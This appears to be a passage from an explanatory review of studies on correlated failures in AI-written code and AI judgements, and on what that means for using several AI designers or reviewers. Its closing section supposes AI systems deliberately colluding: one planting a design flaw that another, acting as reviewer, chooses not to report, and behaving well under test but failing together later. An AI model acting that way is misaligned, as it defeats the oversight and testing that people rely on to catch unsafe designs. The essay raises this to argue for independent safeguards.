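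Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems too strong for the circle mistake. The problem is difficult, but the requirement that points fit inside a circle is hard to misread. They found a better example of ambiguity in two conditions about angles. One can measure an angle from either side, as 170° or 190°. Comparing the first figure with a limit just below 180°, or the second with a limit just above it, gives the same answer in exact arithmetic. But the comparison function that every version had to use has limited precision, so the two methods disagree when an angle is very close to the limit. In 1986, some students' programs failed for a similar reason because they compared cosines instead of angles.

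### How much the vote helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. On average, majority voting reduced failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged fewer than 0.5 failures per million. Voting helped the student programs far more, reducing their failures from 698 to 37. The groups of AI versions therefore failed more than three times as often as the groups of student versions, although the AI versions were better individually.

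The circle mistake explains why. On the 419 shared inputs, a single version fails with probability about 0.375, which contributes 157 failures per million to the average version. A majority of three fails on these inputs with probability about 0.31, which contributes 131 per million, practically all the failures left after voting. Voting eliminated nearly all the other failures, most of which came from the one very poor version.

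This protection against a bad version benefits a buyer who cannot tell good versions from bad ones in advance. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. The chance of getting a system with no observed failures also rose, from 56 per cent with one version to 68 per cent with three.

Ron and colleagues consider their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is "a useful engineering strategy". They emphasise that 11,844 of the groups never failed. But 10,296 of those groups contained at least two versions that never failed on their own, so the third version could not have changed the result. Among the 7,000 groups with at least two faulty versions, voting masked every failure in only 1,548. The other 5,452 failed an average of about 416 times each, more than a typical single version with the circle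 mistake contributes to the average.

The experiment covers only one problem. Each combination of agent, model and language had only one attempt, so the results do not show how much repeated attempts by the same model would differ. The models' training data may also have included the problem and later accounts of its traps, because Knight and Leveson printed the specification in their 1986 paper.

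### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers a much broader range of tasks. The researchers started with 1,651 programming contest problems. They removed 824 as too difficult and 342 as too easy, because shared failures are hard to study when nearly every program fails or nearly every program is right. They also removed 255 with short reference solutions and six that allowed several valid outputs.

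For each of the remaining 224 problems, twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompts, for a total of 900 programs per problem. One prompt only stated the task, another also asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-v3.2 and several smaller ones, but none of the largest models available.

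Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40 per cent of the total passed everything. The remaining 19 per cent had faults that only the fuller tests revealed, and the data on shared failures came from these programs. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

Each pair of faulty programs was scored by how many standard deviations the number of tests that both failed was above the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they share all three, the pair scores (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about two thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly.

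On edge cases the average score rose to 3.39, and 72 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly. The rise in the score overstates the change, because more tests allow higher scores. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests but about 4.4 on 21. As a fraction of these values, the overlap still grew, from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. A safety system would most need its versions to differ on edge cases.

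To find out what this overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes among three and five programs. A group succeeded on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Their main measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the share of the gain available under independence that voting actually achieved. For example, if single programs succeed 88 per cent of the time, independence would raise this to 95 per cent and voting actually raises it to 91, the effectiveness is 3/7, or 0.43. The results were:

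| How the group was chosen | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The paper does not explain how the figure for one program could be 0.88 when only about 68 per cent of the programs that survived the filter passed every test. The effectiveness figures are more useful for comparing groups, because they account for differences in program quality.

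No mixture of models in this study did better than the best single model. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS (an open model from OpenAI), had a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs gave a worse result than using one program.

Calculating the gain under independence treats all tests in a set as equally difficult. Nogueira and colleagues list this as a limitation, and separating edge cases from ordinary tests only partly removes it. But as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, unequal difficulty does reduce reliability, even if the programs share no particular fault.

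Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand to see what faults they had in common. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on the size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. On another problem, 254 programs took too long because they calculated the answer step by step instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of these.

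### Pairing AI programs with human ones

The most encouraging results come from a third study, also published in July 2026, in which Almeida and colleagues examined one-out-of-two systems on three contest tasks. The first was the "3n+1" problem, which van der Meulen and Revilla had also studied. The second was to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another (the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to it), and the third was to find the prime factors of a factorial. Fourteen models produced 24,800 programs for each task. The human programs were written before language models were in common use.

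Their measure is the improvement ratio, the average probability of failure of a single program divided by that of a pair. If single programs fail on one input in 10,000 and pairs on one in a million, the ratio is 100. If the programs in a pair failed independently, the ratio would be 10,000, the inverse of a single program's failure probability.

Almeida and colleagues imitated better development by removing the least reliable programs step by step, then recalculated the ratio at each stage. This allowed them to compare human and AI programs of the same average reliability. Two of their comparisons show how much the result depends on the task:

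| | 3n+1 | Dividing a factorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability of one program | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One human and one AI program | 6,342 | 407 |
| Ratio under independence | 10,000 | 100,000 |

In both cases, a human program and an AI program made the best pair. For 3n+1, such pairs failed about 1.6 times as often as pairs of independent programs would, but for the factorial task they failed about 250 times as often. Pairs drawn at random from all the programs did worse. For 3n+1, they failed 561 times as often as independent pairs would, which was still well below the ratio for two AI programs because many of the random pairs were two human programs.

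This fits Littlewood and Miller's model of forced diversity, in which pairs do well if inputs that are hard for one group are easy for the other. Before any filtering, 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for 3n+1 were hard for the human programmers, whose programs failed on them about 43 per cent of the time. Programs from commercial AI models failed on them only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The test range contains exactly 3,725 inputs whose first number is larger than the second, so the likely cause is the familiar mistake of assuming the first number is smaller. The same tests were hard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their programs often seem to contain the mistake too.

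A large difference between AI and human programs does not always help. On the task of factorising a factorial, the AI programs failed almost every test, while the human programs did much better. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the AI programs may have printed their answers in the wrong format. Pairing two of the AI programs reduced failures by a factor of only about 1.15.

The ratios were also much smaller without the filtering, at about 2.3 for 3n+1, 8.2 for factorising and 15.2 for division when Almeida and colleagues paired human programs with the full range of valid AI programs. Someone who commissions one ordinary program from a human and one from an AI should expect a gain of roughly this size rather than one in the thousands.

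### Results better than independence

In some pools for 3n+1, pairs of one human and one AI program failed together less often than independent programs would. Almeida and colleagues interpret this as negative correlation, meaning that when one program fails, the other is less likely to fail. In one comparison, pairs of AI programs in C++ and Java also did better than independent programs would. At an average failure probability of 1 in 20,000, their ratio was 44,378, compared with 20,000 under independence.

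The models of the 1980s allow such results, but Almeida and colleagues warn that the most extreme ones are unreliable. As they remove more programs, the remaining failures become so few that a single type of fault can dominate the calculation. Their largest ratio, for human programs paired with programs from open-weight models, was over 2.9 million, or 29 times the figure for independence. They call this ratio deceptive and attribute the reliability of these pairs almost entirely to the human programs.

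The problem also affects some less extreme figures. For factorising at an average failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the paper reports ratios of 2,093 for human pairs and 1,206 for AI pairs, and concludes that the human programs were more diverse. But the human pool contains 2,091 perfect programs and the AI pool 1,205. With 99 tests, this average amounts to about two failures in the whole human pool and one in the AI pool. The formula gives the reported ratios if it allows a program to be paired with itself and no two faulty programs fail on the same test. If so, the comparison reflects the sizes of the two pools rather than their diversity.

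A pair of one human and one AI program cannot contain the same program twice, so these results avoid that problem, but they can still depend on few failures. At 1 in 100,000, the human pool for the division task contains only about 27 failures across all its programs and all 5,000 tests. The human pool for 3n+1 at 1 in 10,000 contains about 4,000, which makes the ratio of 6,342 more credible.

Even a sound result for these pairs may not carry over to new projects because, as Almeida and colleagues point out, people increasingly write software with AI assistance. A company that wanted one human and one AI version would have to ensure that the human team did not use similar models, or much of the difference between the versions might disappear.

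### Why the conclusions differ

All three studies found that AI-written versions usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some of the studies are more favourable to diversity than others, partly because they use different voting rules. In Ron and colleagues' data, majority votes among three versions failed on average 131 times per million inputs. With the same programs, requiring only one correct version out of two would have reduced the average to about 57. Almeida and colleagues used this more forgiving rule throughout, but it suits only systems with a safe state.

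The choice of programs matters at least as much. Nogueira and colleagues removed problems that most models solved and kept programs with many remaining faults. Almeida and colleagues kept easy problems and filtered the programs until most were perfect, which makes a pair more likely to include at least one program without faults. Ron and colleagues were in between, using a difficult problem and an acceptance test that missed a rare but widespread mistake.

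The studies also used different models. The coding agents in the June study could run and correct their programs before submitting them, whereas the July studies mostly used older or smaller models that wrote a program in response to a single prompt. The evidence is mixed on whether better models produce more diverse programs. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, but the agents in the June study were mostly stronger still, and more than a third of their versions contained the circle mistake.

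The evidence conflicts most clearly on whether mixing programming languages helps. Almeida and colleagues recommend it because of ratios such as the 44,378 for C++ and Java. Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit, with effectiveness rising from 0.37 to 0.44. In the June study, versions in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. The modest estimate is more convincing because it comes from 224 problems and does not depend on heavily filtered pools. It also agrees with the earlier findings on contest programs written by people.

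All these tasks are much smaller than real safety software. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, since they are self-contained and precisely specified, and that diversity missing here is unlikely to appear in larger systems. Larger systems give designers more chances to misread a requirement in the same way, but they also leave more room for different designs. Avizienis conceded that very simple specifications allow little diversity. Larger systems could therefore show either more or less diversity than these tasks.

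## Whether diverse AI designers would fail independently

A company that does not trust one AI model to design a bridge, a chip or a drug could ask models from several suppliers to do it. Whether those models would make the same mistakes is easier to study on exam questions and forecasts than on designs, because someone can mark each answer right or wrong.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer:

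| | Stanford's HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random figure | 97.5% | 100% |

The random figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options instead of four.

More accurate models shared a larger proportion of their wrong answers. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models from different companies would share about 74 per cent of their wrong answers if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. If both came from the same company, the figure would be only about two percentage points higher.

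These percentages show how alike two models are when both fail, but not how often they fail together.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models agreed across all questions with how often they would agree based on their accuracy alone. For example, two independent models that are each right on 70 per cent of four-option questions would agree on about 52 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, halfway between 52 and 100, their similarity score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models had higher scores, so their mistakes were more alike.

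Better models need not converge in this way, because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out. Measured correlations also vary widely between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Human forecasters typically reach 0.1 to 0.3. Claude and Gemini alone had a correlation of 0.74 on those questions, but only 0.12 on the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. A buyer who measures the overlap on one kind of task therefore cannot assume that it will be the same on another.

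### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 75 per cent of the models that miss a question choose one tempting option, and the rest split 15 and 10 per cent between the other two. Two models that choose independently will then agree about 60 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.1²). The average on HELM could arise this way without any special connection between the models.

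Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) pursued this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by reanalysing data from the 2025 leaderboard study, which Nikhil Garg had also worked on. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, to account for tempting wrong answers as well. After they adjusted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

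But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions are classed as hard, and little correlation is left to explain. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. They concluded that they could not tell from the HELM data whether its models share blind spots. In the more varied Hugging Face collection, they found two clusters of models. These matched developers and model families better than they matched strengths in particular subjects, so some of the shared structure there is probably real.

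Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden success probabilities makes the models look independent once those probabilities are known. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as ordinary difficulty.

For someone who relies on several AI models, this dispute is about the cause of the overlap, not its size. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, versions fail together even though only the difficulty of the inputs connects them. But the cause affects the remedy, because adding a different kind of designer may not help much if a calculation is hard for everyone, while a person or a differently trained model might get it right if it is hard only for models with a certain training.

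Human judgements can measure how hard an example is independently of the models. An example that people also find hard is more likely to be hard in itself, while one that only the models get wrong suggests that they share a weakness. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used such judgements, including ten people's labels for each example in one dataset, and found that difficulty explained only part of the shared failures.

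### When every model is wrong

Even an accurate measure of how often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often a whole group does. Here are two groups of three models, X, Y and Z, answering four questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, as independence would predict. At least one model in the first group is right on every question, but every model in the second group is wrong on question 1. The first group is therefore better if one right answer is enough. The second is better under majority voting, which fails on one question there and on three in the first group.

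*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 67 models from 21 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All 67 gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so no method of voting or picking the best answer could have solved them. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also be errors in the answer key.

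Adding more models has limited value because their errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated with one another at about 0.65, after adjustments for extreme values. Averaging the models' answers removes their random differences but leaves the error they share.

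### Why models err alike, and what a buyer can change

Overlapping training data is a plausible reason for AI designers to make the same mistakes, and the most direct evidence comes from image recognition. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found that training data affected which images a model got wrong more than its architecture did. Two models with very different architectures trained on the same images made more similar mistakes than two models with the same architecture trained on very different images. The researchers suggest that models trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. For example, if nearly every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, any model trained on those photographs can learn to look for grass instead of the cow.

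Developers of large language models rely heavily on text collected from the web, and *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that their datasets often overlap. A buyer may not be able to find out what a finished model has learned, and cannot change it. The buyer could give each model different reference books or test data, but that leaves the original training in place.

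Mistakes can also pass from one model to another, because developers use existing models to write training examples, filter data and teach new models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces such links through papers, code and dataset descriptions. Some ran through several intermediate datasets or models, and developers did not always know about them. Kim and colleagues found that on HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. A hidden link might explain this, although neither company had announced any connection.

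A buyer can ask suppliers which base model each model was adapted from and avoid models that share one. But how much models share does not directly predict how much their errors overlap. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compared ways of adapting a base model to language tasks. One method left 99.92 per cent of the base model's parameters unchanged, while another could change all of them. Models adapted by the first method were about as alike in whom they failed as models adapted by the second.

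Models built with similar methods also seem more likely to share errors. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised agreement on errors by about eight percentage points on Hugging Face. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make models diverse. Buyers can easily choose different architectures or suppliers, but the benefit is likely to be modest. Among fifteen models, Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within a supplier's family and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

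Developers also select their models with the same public tests. If each trains several candidates and releases the one with the best score, a weakness that doesn't lower the score can remain in all the released models. The audit of model ancestry found test questions in training material, often expanded or rewritten, which could strengthen this effect. Shared tests might therefore make models more alike, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

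Testing is the cause of shared failures that a buyer can influence most easily. The buyer can write private tests and use a different set for each supplier, as Knight and Leveson did for each program in 1986. A supplier's models may still share weaknesses that none of the tests can reveal.

A buyer could measure how different the models are instead of relying on labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and ran them through a file compressor. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they contain similar patterns. Tieman and Markou adjusted the result to remove similarities that come only from how often each character occurs.

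They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance and 1 means complete overlap, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference on its own. The method could help a buyer choose between suppliers, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Hard questions may explain some of this excess, because the calculation accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for the difficulty of each question.

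The larger change would be to include a designer that is not a language model. In Almeida and colleagues' contest data, pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one worked better than pairing two human-written or two AI-written programs on two of the three tasks. A bridge builder could similarly check a model's calculation with an older engineering formula or a physical test.

### Designs that cannot vote

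Voting works for programs because two correct programs should give the same output for the same input. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because each had a single correct behaviour. But two correct designs can have little in common. An arch and a suspension bridge, for example, can both carry traffic safely across the same river. If three designers propose arches and one proposes a suspension bridge, the vote shows a common preference but does not show that the fourth design is wrong. Averaging the designs would be worse, because an arch pushes outwards on its supports while suspension cables pull inwards on theirs.

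Two drugs for the same disease can also be different molecules with different side effects. A patient who took all the candidates would risk the side effects of each, and the drugs might interact. Chips are a partial exception, because two chips with different internal designs can be required to produce identical outputs. Engineers can compare the outputs in simulation or put both chips into one machine, as Boeing did with the 777's processors. But identical outputs do not show that either chip will stay cool enough or last for ten years.

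The client usually builds only one design. Different programs on an aircraft can run during every flight, so one can compensate when another fails, but an unbuilt bridge design can't compensate for a failure in the bridge that was built. Having several designers can help only if someone uses their work to choose a better design or to find mistakes in the chosen one.

Choosing between different AIs' answers is difficult even when there is a right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A client with fifteen bridge designs may likewise have a sound one among them but no reliable way to identify it.

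Choosing a design is more like the acceptance test in Randell's recovery blocks than a vote, because someone has to judge whether each proposal is good enough. Diversity can still help in three ways.

Some design questions have a single right answer. For example, the greatest bending moment (a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam) in a simple beam of span L with an evenly spread load w is wL²/8. A load of 30 kilonewtons per metre over 20 metres gives 1,500 kilonewton-metres. If a detailed computer model gives 750 because someone entered half the load, a separate hand calculation will expose the mistake. But if the modeller and the checker both take 30 from the client's brief when the real load is 45, both will get 1,500 instead of 2,250. A useful check therefore includes working out the load separately.

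Several reviewers can look for faults in one design, and a single warning is enough to prompt an investigation. If each reviewer misses a fifth of serious faults and they miss them independently, three reviewers will all miss 0.8 per cent. But if there are 5 per cent that no reviewer can detect, and each reviewer still misses a fifth overall, all three will miss about 5.4 per cent. That is nearly seven times as many, and adding reviewers cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

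AI reviewers' judgments seem to overlap a good deal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software packages. The number of positive votes per package varied about three times as much as it would have with independent models, so the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent reviewers.

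AI reviewers may also be too lenient towards designs by similar models. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model, which was right on 41 per cent of multiple-choice versions of the same questions. It accepted 67 per cent of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which was right on 51 per cent. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A client who has an AI system design a bridge would therefore do better to choose a reviewer that makes different mistakes, even if it is slightly less accurate.

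A client can add a safeguard that operates while the system is in use and relies on a different principle, as nuclear regulators prefer. For example, a relief valve on a chemical tank opens when the pressure gets too high, whether the cause is a faulty controller or a miscalculated reaction. Unlike a rejected design, the valve is in place when the tank is in danger. But it may be too small to release the gas fast enough if its designer relied on the same underestimate of how much gas the reaction can produce.

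The exam, forecasting and grading studies give reason to expect AI designers' errors to overlap in engineering work, but they do not measure that overlap. Engineering adds calculations, standards and physical tests that might catch shared mistakes before anyone builds the design. It also involves longer chains of assumptions, which give models more chances to make the same error.

### A hazard missing from the specification

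Suppose a library wants an automated store for old documents, with robots to fetch the boxes. The specification requires that no fire can start, that no water touches the paper, and that running costs are as low as possible. It doesn't mention the technician who goes in several times a year to repair the robots.

Five AI models from different companies each propose adding nitrogen to the room until the air contains 8 per cent oxygen, compared with 21 per cent in normal air. Paper will not burn at that level, but a person who walks in can faint within minutes and die. None of the checks reveals this danger. Separate calculations confirm the oxygen level, and reviewers confirm that every design meets every requirement. A formal proof of the control program would also succeed.

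The five designs agree, and all are unsafe. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty is 1 whenever someone is inside, so a sixth design from the same specification would add no protection. Voting could even do harm, because the client may take five matching designs as strong evidence of safety.

Real models might well do better than this. The danger of nitrogen in closed rooms is well known, and a capable model may add an oxygen alarm or ask whether people will enter, without being told to. Shared training then helps, since all the models may have learned about the danger. It helps much less with a local fact, such as a cleaner who uses the store as a short cut at night. A designer could learn that only by asking or by visiting the building.

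Defenders of diversity can reply that designs often differ where a specification is incomplete. One model might propose fireproof cabinets in normal air, and another might add an alarm and a lock that keeps the door shut while oxygen is low. An engineer who asks why only one design has an alarm may discover that the specification left out the technician. In the PODS reactor project, comparing finished programs exposed similar gaps in the specification.

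The reply works only if at least one designer notices the gap. Suppose each AI designer has a 30 per cent chance of asking whether people enter the store. If they ask independently, the chance that at least one of five asks is 83 per cent. Now suppose that in 60 per cent of such projects the word "automated" leads every designer to assume an empty room, and in the other 40 per cent each independently has a 75 per cent chance of asking. Each still asks 30 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of five asks is only 40 per cent, and adding more designers would not raise it above that.

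Someone also has to investigate the difference instead of discarding it by majority vote. Five sound designs may differ in hundreds of harmless ways, and the alarm is only one of the differences to check. A client who chooses the cheapest design that meets the specification may even reject the one with the alarm, because it costs more and the specification doesn't require an alarm.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that, in software, groups of different models restore independence only for faults "within the specification's reach". A second team would be more useful if it were not given the specification and were instead asked to list everyone who might be harmed, based on the site and interviews with staff. The teams would then have different information as well as different models. They could still miss the cleaner if nobody on the staff mentioned the short cut.

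### Accidental and deliberate coincidence

All these statistics concern accidental failures. In the library example, the models make the same mistake without intending harm or considering each other. AI systems might also coordinate deliberately, for example if one designs a flaw and another that reviews the design chooses not to report it. Goel and colleagues mention in passing that similarity between AI agents could help them cooperate, but also scheme together.

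Neither the difficulty function nor a measured error correlation can bound the risk of deliberate coordination. Eckhardt and Lee's formula requires that one version's result not affect another's, which is false for systems that coordinate. Reliability tests also depend on a system treating a simulated demand like a real one. Coordinating systems could behave well on every test and fail together only when it suited them, so a low correlation in testing would be no evidence about what they would do later.

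Keeping the systems from exchanging messages would make coordination harder, but two copies of one model may reach the same decision without communicating. Using different models reduces that risk by an unknown amount. Safeguards that do not depend on the systems' cooperation, such as a relief valve that people have sized and tested themselves, help against both accidental and deliberate failures.
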